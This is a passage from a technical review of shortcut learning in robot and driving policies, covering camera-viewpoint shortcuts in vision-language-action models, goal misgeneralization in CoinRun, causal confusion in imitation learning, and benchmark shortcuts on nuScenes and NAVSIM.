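Xing and colleagues give a second formula, an upper bound for sub-datasets that overlap. The bound falls to zero when the sub-datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints, but this is wrong if the tasks and viewpoints occur at different frequencies in each, because the shortcut then remains. Suppose the left camera and the cup each appear in 90% of the recordings in one sub-dataset and 10% in the other, independently within each. Both sub-datasets contain every task and viewpoint, but 82% of the left-camera recordings in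 the combined data involve the cup.

### Swapping viewpoints in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In all ten tasks they used, the robot had to put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl's starting position varied, and the instruction included it, for example "in the top drawer". They removed a second bowl from the scene so that only one object could be the target.

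Each experiment used two sub-datasets. One combined a range of viewpoints with a set of bowl positions, and the other combined different viewpoints with different positions. Each policy was trained on both and then tested with the combinations reversed. A policy that relied on the viewpoint would reach for the place where the bowl had been in training with that viewpoint.

They tested three policies:

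- Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instruction
- MiniVLA, a VLA with fewer than a billion weights
- π0, Physical Intelligence's earlier model, which had already trained on large robot datasets.

In addition to the success measurements, people watched videos of the attempts and gave each a shortcut score: 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous movement, and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction, even if it failed.

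For all three policies, widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset or moving the two ranges closer together reduced the shortcuts. In some settings, success in the reversed tests rose from zero. The shortcut score usually improved first, so a policy stopped reaching for the wrong place before it learned to complete the task. Using more bowl positions also helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, probably because that policy had no instruction to indicate what mattered.

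π0's earlier training did not protect it from learning the shortcut during fine-tuning. The experiments don't show how common such failures are, however, because Xing and colleagues deliberately chose viewpoints near the point where each policy's behavior changed. They also used different settings for each policy, so the results do not rank them.

Increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten, but giving every task its own viewpoint, reduced MiniVLA's success in the reversed tests to zero. Each viewpoint now identified exactly one task. To prevent shortcuts, the viewpoint has to vary independently of the task.

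### The spoon and the can

Policies trained on the full OXE collection made similar mistakes. In a simulator called SIMPLER, Xing and colleagues told three of them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge sub-dataset. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in the RT-1 sub-dataset. The scene apparently triggered a task that had appeared with it in training, despite the instruction. Xing and colleagues did not identify which feature of the scene was responsible, and a dataset this large contains many candidates.

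Xing and colleagues then created the problem deliberately on a real robot arm. A tissue bag and a snack bag lay on the table in front of two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations from the left camera with the instruction to put the tissue bag on a plate, and 20 from the right camera with the instruction to put the snack bag there. After fine-tuning π0 on both sets, they swapped the cameras and tested each condition ten times.

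The robot often picked up the bag that went with the camera instead of the one in the instruction. Two changes to the training data reduced this:

| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original two sets | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

Each bag had been a target from only one camera position, but the new demonstrations with the third object linked the two sets by showing the same task from both positions. They also added data, which may explain part of the gain. The generated images are a cleaner test of the explanation because they changed the viewpoints without adding robot movements. Both improvements are large, but the exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few trials.

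Another experiment tied each object to more of its surroundings. A banana appeared only from the left camera and on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only from the right camera without a tablecloth. A program cut the objects out of the images, filled in the background and pasted each object into the other's scene. It also put the original object back as a distraction, so the policy could not just go for the only object in view. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot. In SIMPLER, similar editing lowered it from 1.0 to 0.68, so the policy still took the shortcut in most attempts. Xing and colleagues focused on the shortcut score here instead of task success because their simplified editing was imprecise.

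They advise keeping some factors fixed when collecting data and varying the others independently of one another. They note that π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoid OXE and use more controlled datasets. They have not tested their image-editing methods on anything as large as OXE, where the computation required and errors in the generated images could be serious problems. Later sections cover other augmentation methods, as well as shortcuts based on past motion and on location.

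### Irrelevant objects in a driving planner

Recorded drives contain similar coincidences. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, give the example of a planner that learns to slow down near a certain building because drivers often slowed there for other reasons. To look for such dependence, they examined SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that represents each road user as a separate set of features:

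1. They removed one road user's features and measured how far the planned path moved.
2. They estimated whether that road user could physically affect the car, based on its position, speed and time to collision.
3. They flagged it if removing it changed the plan a lot but it seemed unable to affect the car.

SparseDrive relied mostly on relevant road users. In individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant road user changed the plan as much as a relevant one did. Removing the flagged road users did not change the open-loop error, so measuring that error would not have revealed the problem.

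The method depends on its own estimate of what is relevant, which it multiplies by the detector's confidence. A half-hidden pedestrian detected with 40% confidence therefore counts as less relevant than one in full view. Such an audit can identify suspicious influences, but removing them automatically could also remove one that should make the car brake.

### When the reward trains the wrong goal

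A correct reward doesn't prevent shortcuts either. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of what they called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In an ordinary failure, the agent gets stuck or moves aimlessly.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. In all 100,000 generated training levels, the coin was at the far right. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. In terms of the definition above, u is the coin's position and v is the end of the level, and the two always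 coincided in training.

The agent's two networks, a value function and a policy, had learned different shortcuts. The value function gave high values to images near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the policy ran straight through it in all 114 cases instead of staying where the estimated value was highest.

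Agents trained on other games behaved similarly. One that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it had relied more on color than on shape. In this case, the training data fitted a goal based on either feature equally well, so whether the agent's goal was wrong depends on what the designers intended.

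Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn a substitute goal because it is simpler than the intended one or provides more frequent feedback. For instance, in a game that rewarded opening chests, an agent learned to collect keys. Collecting keys worked while they were scarce, but when there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

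Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. A follow-up, *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022), reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation and kept using location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

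Later work showed that a success rate can be misleading in this game, because a character running to the right touches many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, and a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than any attempt to find the coins.

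In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved its results, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, so these methods would not recognize a coin in an unusual place as unfamiliar.

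*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains mathematically why rare exceptions may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. If the wrong goal makes the agent lose its whole reward in only a fraction α of the training levels, its average loss is α times that reward, or 0.1% of it when α is 0.001. Ordinary training can stop at such a policy because its average reward is already very close to the best possible. The paper proposes minimizing the agent's largest regret in any level instead, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. That gap is the full reward in levels that expose the wrong goal, however rare those levels are.

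More recently, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict an agent's behavior in new environments from its training. It compares agents from more than 100 training procedures, tests each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and studies how successive stages of training shape the goal an agent pursues.

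## When the policy copies its own past motion

A row of shops or a camera angle becomes a shortcut because of where and how people record the data. The driver's own actions can also become a shortcut, because they affect the next image and the car's speed.

### The brake light on the dashboard

Suppose a car's dashboard has an indicator that lights up as soon as the driver brakes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses this example to compare two identical networks trained on the same drives. One receives the full camera image, and the other receives the image with the dashboard covered. Both learn to predict the driver's actions with little error, but the network that receives the full image drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the indicator is on.

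Braking turns the indicator on, so the indicator is not a reason to brake. This makes no difference in the recordings, where a person works the pedal. Once the network drives, the indicator comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the indicator is on. As a result, when a pedestrian steps out, the indicator stays off and the car doesn't brake.

This is causal confusion, in which the policy treats something that accompanies or results from the expert's action as the cause of that action. The telltale sign is that a policy drives worse when given extra information, even though it predicts the recorded actions just as well or better.

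The error can be written as a difference between two probabilities. If the driver brakes in 5% of frames, then

P(brake | light on) = 1
P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.05

Here "do" means that somebody switches the light on by hand, without touching the pedal. The driver would ignore it, so the second probability is the overall rate of braking. Behavior cloning learns the first probability, but a policy in control of the car needs the second, because the expert's actions no longer determine when the light comes on.

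### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues built the problem from the dashboard example into five simulated tasks. In the video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they displayed the previous action as a small number on the screen. In two simpler control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, they added the previous action to the list of state variables. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without this extra information.

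All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings not used in training. In Pong, the policy given the number had the lower prediction error. But it scored −4.0 when it played, compared with 15.0 for the policy without the number, according to the preprint by de Haan and colleagues. Across the five tasks, policies with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or never did as well.

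A number on the screen is artificial, but a real car does have a record of its own recent path. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained driving policies in the video game GTA V with and without this record:

| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
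| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot, but the policy without the past path did better on all three driving measures. Wang and colleagues had also disturbed the expert's driving during data collection, so the recordings already included some recoveries from mistakes. Other researchers had already noticed that past frames can make a cloned driver perform worse, but De Haan and colleagues were the first to explain this as causal confusion and to propose a remedy based on that explanation.

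### Two kinds of intervention

Their remedy is to find the factors that cause the expert's actions. For the video games, an encoder first turns each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, each ideally describing one thing, such as the height of the ball or the printed digit. They then train a single policy while hiding a random selection of these numbers and telling the network which ones are missing, so that it can act with any selection, or mask. With 30 numbers there are 2³⁰ masks, or about a billion, and recorded data alone may not be enough to identify the right one.

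One kind of intervention tries the masks out in the game. The policy plays an episode with one mask, the computer records the total reward R, and a linear regression fits

R ≈ w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w₃₀G₃₀ + b

where Gₖ is 1 if the policy can see number k and 0 if it cannot. A positive weight wₖ means that seeing the number tends to raise the reward, and the final mask keeps only those numbers. The regression has to estimate 31 values instead of testing a billion masks, but it assumes that the effects of the numbers simply add up.

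In the other kind, the computer finds situations where policies with different masks disagree, the expert gives the right action for each, and the computer favors masks whose policies agree with the expert. In the two control tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. This method did not work in the video games.

The preprint gives these scores for the games, all with the compressed screen:

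| Policy | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action not shown | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Previous action shown | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Shown, best mask found by playing | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
| Shown, random hiding in training only | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

Finding the mask recovered nearly all the lost performance in Pong and about half in Enduro. However, the search took 1,000 episodes per game, and on a real road some of the policies it tried would ignore pedestrians. The method also needs an encoder that keeps the variables separate. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the variables in MountainCar, the reward fell from −137 to −145 when they used trial episodes to find the mask, and from −140 to −165 when they used expert questions.

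### Cars that stop and never restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) found causal confusion in a more realistic setting. They introduced the NoCrash benchmark, in which a run succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time without a collision. Their policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. It learned from an automatic expert that drove using information the policy did not have.

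Typically, the car failed by stopping, for example at a red light, and not starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. Suppose the expert waits at a light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames per second. The car's speed is zero in all 300 frames, and the expert presses the throttle only in the last. The rule "no throttle at zero speed" is right 99.7% of the time. But a car that follows this rule stays at zero speed, so the rule still applies after the light turns green.

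Codevilla and colleagues attributed a failed run to inertia if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with more training data, since more hours of similar driving contained more of the same correlation. In most conditions, their best results came from ten hours of demonstrations rather than 50 or 100.

Leaving out the speed would cause another problem, because the network could not tell whether to accelerate or brake to reach the speed it needs. Codevilla and colleagues therefore kept this input but also trained the encoder to predict the speed from the image. Traffic lights, curves and free space ahead all help with that prediction, which gives the encoder a reason to represent them. The success rates were:

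| Traffic | Training conditions, without speed prediction | Training conditions, with | New town and weather, without | New town and weather, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 72% | 83% | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 28% | 42% | 13% | 24% |

These rates also include collisions and other failures, so they do not show how many stuck cars started moving again because of speed prediction. Some cars still got stuck. Results also varied by chance, even between two networks that differed only in their random seed. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) later proposed solving the same problem with a method that explicitly learns the causes.

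### Why copying scores so well

A policy can copy past actions even without a dashboard light or a speedometer, because successive camera images show how the car has moved and therefore indicate what the driver just did. People rarely change what they are doing from one frame to the next, so the previous action usually predicts the next one very well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this copying the copycat problem, and *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as a tendency to repeat the expert's previous action.

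Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, ten per second, and in each frame the driver is either braking or not. The driver starts braking in ten frames and stops braking in another ten, so the action changes in 2% of frames. One policy always repeats the previous action. Another predicts the action from the road image and is right in 95% of frames, both when the action changes and when it stays the same.

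| Measure | Copies the last action | Watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| Correct frames | 980 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Correct when braking should start | 0 of 10 | 9.5 of 10 on average |

The copying policy is 98% accurate but misses every braking onset. In an open-loop test, each miss lasts only a tenth of a second, because by the next frame the driver has already braked and the policy copies that. In closed loop, there is no driver to copy, so if the car sets off without braking, the policy never brakes. Overall accuracy therefore ranks this policy, which cannot react, above the other one. Scoring only the 20 frames where the action changes would reverse the ranking.

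Similar arithmetic applies to steering, which varies continuously. If σ² is the variance of the steering angle and ρ is the correlation between one frame and the next, the mean squared error of copying is

E[(aₜ − aₜ₋₁)²] = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

With ρ = 0.99, predicting steering from its previous value leaves an error of 2% of the variance. A policy that uses only the road ahead has to explain more than 98% of the variance in steering to do better.

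### Planning without a camera on nuScenes

The same weakness affected a widely used test of driving planners on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. The usual open-loop test measures the average distance between the planner's path and the human driver's over the next three seconds.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, which they call an "impractical toy", without any images. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a navigation command. Its average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a camera-based planner. Its collision rate was slightly higher, 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference came from only two or three of 4,819 samples.

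The navigation command contained part of the answer. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than two meters sideways within the next three seconds. Adding the command reduced the error from 0.35 to 0.29 m.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past positions, since a human driver had produced them. Their version kept only the ego status, and they scored all planners with the same program. They also measured how often a planned path ran into the edge of the road:

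| Planner | Average error | Paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Ego status, no camera | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD, camera and ego status | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| UniAD, camera and ego status | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| UniAD, no ego status | 1.03 m | 1.93% |
| VAD, no ego status | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| Straight on at the present speed | 0.83 m | 8.62% |

Going straight gave a lower error than either camera-based planner without ego status. The car drives straight in 73.9% of the data, and in those cases its current motion predicts most of its later motion.

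Li and colleagues next gave VAD false inputs. When they blanked the images, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. When they set the speed to zero and left the images intact, the error rose to 6.16 m. The small effect of the blank images is stronger evidence of a fault than the large effect of the false speed, because a stationary car really would not get far in three seconds.

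Speed is relevant to driving, so a planner should use it. But in a recording, the speed also reflects what the human driver has seen. If the driver has slowed for a pedestrian, the planner can infer from the deceleration that it should slow down, even when the image is blank. This cue is missing when the planner drives the car itself, because no human is controlling the speed.

A low error on nuScenes is therefore not evidence that a planner uses its cameras well. Averaging over the whole test can even hide the benefit of using them. When Li and colleagues also trained a simple planner to recognize the map, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Turns made up only 13% of the test, so the overall result got worse. Other benchmarks built from recorded drives appear to have a similar problem, since DrivoR scored 72.9 on NAVSIM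 without cameras.

### Hiding past actions and objects

The simplest remedy is to hide the car's past motion at random during training, so that the policy cannot always copy it. ChauffeurNet, a driving system described by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, used this method. De Haan and colleagues found that a version that hides random features helped in MountainCar and Hopper. In the video games, it improved only UpNDown and made Pong worse (last row of their scores).

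*Fighting Copycat Agents* tries to remove information about the previous action from the features, using only recorded data. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) instead uses the change from one action to the next as a training signal, and reports better results than earlier solutions.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, hide whole objects. Their method, OREO, works as follows:

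1. A network learns to rebuild the images from a vocabulary of 512 codes, with one code for each region of the image. Similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes.
2. While the policy trains, the computer drops each code with a probability of one half.
3. All regions with a dropped code disappear from the policy's features together.

Suppose a printed digit covers four regions. If each region disappears independently half the time, the whole digit is missing in only one training pass out of 16. If all four share a code, they disappear together and the digit is missing in half of the passes, so the policy has to learn other cues.

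Park and colleagues first showed that even the ordinary scoreboard in Pong can mislead a cloned policy. A policy trained with the score visible averaged 3.1 points when the score was visible during play and −15.6 when it was covered. A policy trained with the score covered averaged about 16 in both conditions.

They then tested OREO on 27 games with the previous action on the screen. Scores were scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. The mean rose from 73.2% with behavior cloning to 105.6%, but the median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so large gains in some games account for much of the rise in the mean. In CARLA, with 150 demonstrations, success increased from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 18% to 30% on longer routes with other road users. Ordinary random hiding reached 26% on those longer routes, and with only four training runs per method, the gap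 between 26% and 30% may be due to chance.

OREO hides objects without determining which ones matter, so it is as likely to hide the pedestrian as the brake light. It relies on the policy learning to use everything in view.

### Using the driver's gaze

People tend to look at what they are responding to, so eye tracking can supply some of the missing information. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in CARLA, along with where they looked. For each image i, they build a map of attention:

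gᵢ ∝ Σⱼ α^|j| N((xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|))

Each term is a round spot centered on the point where the person looked j frames later, or earlier if j is negative. Since α and β are below 1, spots from more distant frames are fainter and wider. Future frames help because people often look at something just before it becomes important. The training loss is

L = L_BC + λ‖φ(ψ(o)) − g‖²

where L_BC is the behavior-cloning loss, ψ is the encoder and φ(ψ(o)) shows how strongly the encoder responds to each part of the image. The second term rewards the encoder for responding where the person looked. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

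Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GABRIL improved on behavior cloning by 179% more than the next best method did in Atari, and by 76% more in CARLA. These percentages compare improvements, not success rates, so if the next best method added 10 points, GABRIL would have added about 28 in Atari and 18 in CARLA.

Other methods also use gaze. Biswas and colleagues train on copies of an image with either the important or the unimportant parts blurred, and CGL penalizes a network for ignoring places where the person looked. Some earlier methods need gaze data even when the policy is in use.

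All of these methods rely on experts looking at what causes their actions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts can be distracted. Drivers also check the speedometer, which may lead the encoder to attend to the dashboard, and they notice some hazards without looking straight at them.

### Adjusting for context in CausalVAD

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, address dependence on the car's own past speed and acceleration along with shortcuts from the scene. Their method uses a standard formula from causal inference, called backdoor adjustment:

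P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Suppose S is a braking vehicle ahead, Y is the decision to slow down and Z is whether the car is at a junction. Suppose also that drivers slow down for a braking vehicle in 80% of cases at junctions and 60% elsewhere. If 90% of braking vehicles in the recordings are at junctions, ordinary training uses an overall rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 78%. If 20% of all driving takes place at junctions, the adjusted rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 64%. The adjustment removes the influence of how often braking vehicles and junctions occur together.

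A real planner has no ready-made list of contexts. Tang and colleagues therefore group the features of a trained VAD planner into 19 typical patterns: ten for objects, three for the map and six for the movements of road users. Added modules estimate how much of a feature the context predicts and subtract a share of it. They then repeated the false-speed test on nuScenes, with a small version of VAD for comparison:

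| Speed given to the planner | Error, small VAD | Error, CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Half | 3.80 m | 2.84 m |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |

Tang and colleagues present this as much greater robustness. CausalVAD's errors are smaller throughout, but its error was also smaller before the speed was altered. Setting the speed to zero multiplies the error by about 9 for both planners, and halving the speed multiplies it by about 5 for both. The proportional increases differ clearly only at the unrealistic speed of 100 m/s. One possible reason for the similar increases is that the 19 patterns describe objects, the map and other road users, but not the car's own motion.

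The closed-loop results are better evidence that driving improved. On Bench2Drive, CausalVAD completed 19.4% of routes, compared with 14.2% for the small VAD. DriveMoE, a planner that Tang and colleagues describe as specifically optimized for closed-loop driving, completed 48.6%.

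## Remembering places instead of seeing the road

A planner can also plan without the current camera image if it has stored what a place looks like, because a street's lanes, crossings and usual traffic change little between drives. In 2026, two groups used the NAVSIM benchmark to study how much planners depend on such knowledge. They disagree about whether planners memorize the places in their training data.

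### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM gives a planner the sensor data from one recorded moment and the ego status. The planner returns a path for the next four seconds and receives no further images. A simple simulation then moves the car along this path on a map seen from above, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. This lets the benchmark score the consequences of a plan, such as a collision, instead of its distance from the human driver's path (*NAVSIM*, 2024).

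The score for one scene is

PDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

- NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves it.
- EP measures progress, as a share of the distance that a rule-based planner with exact knowledge of the scene could safely cover.
- TTC is 0 if the car, at its current speed and heading, would at any point be too close in time to a collision, and otherwise 1.
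- C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits.

A plan that makes 90% of the possible progress and meets every other condition scores 100 × (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12 = 95.8. A slower plan with 80% progress scores 91.7. But if the faster plan takes one corner of the car off the road, it scores 0. So slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents a zero in more than about 4% of such scenes.

NAVSIM applies the formula to each scene and then averages the results. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to the average subscores instead. DrivoR's average subscores would give 92.5, but its actual score is 93.7. The lower figure counts some failures twice, because a plan that causes a collision usually also fails the TTC condition.

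NAVSIM also removed easy scenes, in which keeping the same speed and direction scored more than 80. This lowered the average score of that rule from 79 to 22.

In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) reconstructed each scene in three dimensions to build the second stage of NAVSIM v2, which uses shifted starting positions. They generated camera images from positions the car might have reached four seconds later, up to two meters to either side of the human driver's path. The planner makes a new plan from each position, and positions close to where its first plan ended count most. The final score, called EPDMS, multiplies the results of the two stages. It also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping.

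Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found that the two-stage score tracked closed-loop results better than a single-stage score did. But the closed-loop simulator gave the planners exact maps and object positions, so this comparison could not show whether a camera-based planner had memorized a street.

### Replacing the cameras with earlier drives

Löwens and colleagues wanted to know how much of a NAVSIM score depends on reacting to the traffic in the scene. They modified DrivoR, whose encoder summarizes the camera images in 64 tokens, as follows:

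1. They ran the encoder on every recorded moment in the training set and stored its tokens with the car's position and heading.
2. For each test scene, the program looks up as many as ten stored moments within 20 m, with at most one from any earlier drive.
3. A small network adds each moment's position relative to the car and compresses its 64 tokens to eight.
4. The planner receives these tokens in place of the current images, along with the ego status.

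Löwens and colleagues then trained the planner further on the stored tokens. For the lookup, they added an exact position, which NAVSIM does not normally give planners. Most of the retrieved moments came from drives several weeks before or after the test scene, so they can show a crossing, or that a street tends to be crowded, but not a pedestrian who is stepping out now.

The table compares this version with three others. The high-definition map in the third row supplies lanes, crossings and stop lines, but no camera features.

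| Input besides ego status | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 99.0 | 98.9 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| Features from earlier drives | 98.3 | 98.5 | 95.3 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| High-definition map | 97.9 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
| None | 96.1 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 62.8 | 72.9 |

Stored features recovered nearly all of the performance lost by removing the cameras. Even a single retrieved moment per scene was enough to reach 89.8. The features' success at keeping the car on the road is unsurprising, because road layouts rarely change. The high collision score needs more explanation, because the planner has no information about where the other cars are.

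Part of the explanation is that the planner with stored features drove more slowly than the camera-based one, especially where dense traffic was likely, and a slow car meets fewer road users in four seconds. Driving slowly also means less progress, but the formula penalizes that only mildly.

The planner also uses the ego status. Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which it stopped for a red light or a crossing, and found that the recorded car was usually already braking at the start. As on nuScenes, the braking indicated that there was a reason to stop, while the stored features indicated where. In scenes with a vehicle ahead, the ego status alone was often enough, but across the whole benchmark it leaves the score more than 20 points short.

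On NAVSIM v2, the planner scored 45.0 with stored features, 46.7 with cameras and 28.3 with neither. The additional stage therefore did little to separate a planner with cameras from one with stored features, which don't show the current traffic.

### Where stored features are not enough

Löwens and colleagues repeated the comparison in closed loop on Bench2Drive, RealEngine and HUGSIM. Bench2Drive has 220 routes with difficult traffic situations in the CARLA simulator. RealEngine and HUGSIM generate realistic images from recorded scenes as the car moves.

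| Test | Cameras | Stored features | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

RealEngine offers the clearest comparison because its open-loop and closed-loop tests use the same scenes and the same short time span. Stored features worked as well as cameras in open loop but fell 16 points behind in closed loop, where the ego status no longer comes from a human driver after the first step. When the simulator added road users who were not in the recording, the planner with stored features did even worse than the one with neither stored features nor cameras. These tests are small, with 14 basic scenes and 21 with added road users.

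On Bench2Drive, every route starts with the car standing still, so the ego status gives no hint. The routes also last much longer than four seconds, which leaves more time for a collision. On 30 routes involving pedestrians or cyclists, the success rate was 36.7% with cameras and 3.3% with stored features. But the planner with stored features completed all five routes where another vehicle merges from a slip road, because it had learned to slow down before each of these merges.

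The Bench2Drive gap is harder to interpret because Löwens and colleagues changed how the planner with stored features selects paths, but not how the camera-based planner does. The planner with stored features often chose not to move at all, so they had it select the path with the most predicted progress, regardless of predicted collisions. This raised its score from 26.6 to 34.7, but it may also have removed some of the caution that helped on NAVSIM.

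HUGSIM shows that longer drives alone do not make a test demanding. Its episodes lasted up to 56 seconds for the planner with stored features, yet cameras added only about four points. The scenarios come from 12 routes, most of them straight. Löwens and colleagues recommend tests that add road users the car has to react to, and they warn against concluding from the NAVSIM results that real cars need cameras less.

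### Training without Pittsburgh

The ordinary DrivoR, which has cameras but no stored features, could still have memorized places in its weights. To test this, Löwens and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh scenes from the training data and tested the model on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIM v2. If it had relied on memorized streets, its score should have fallen, but it rose from 39.0 to 42.7.

They did the same with two simulated towns in Bench2Drive, and the driving score barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2. They conclude that memorizing locations is unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance.

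### Testing planners in separate places

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. They found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the original version of NAVSIM lie within four meters of a training scene. They then divided the four cities in the data into separate areas for training and testing, which reduced this share to 0.2%.

A planner's scores on the old and new test sets aren't directly comparable, because the sets contain different scenes. A small network that receives only the car's own motion scored 2.3 points higher on the new set than on the old one. Poh and colleagues therefore trained one copy of each planner on the original training set and another on the new one, and tested both on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither copy had trained on these scenes, but the original training set often included other drives through the same places.

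Three of the planners use sensors. DiffusionDrive receives camera and lidar data, while LTF and DrivoR receive only camera images. The last two columns divide the scenes by whether a drive in the original training set had passed within five meters in roughly the same direction.

| Planner | Original training set | Separate places | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
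| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Own motion only | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The two training sets differ in more than their overlap with the test scenes. For example, the new one contains about 50% more scenes from Singapore. The last row shows roughly how much such differences affect a planner that cannot recognize a place.

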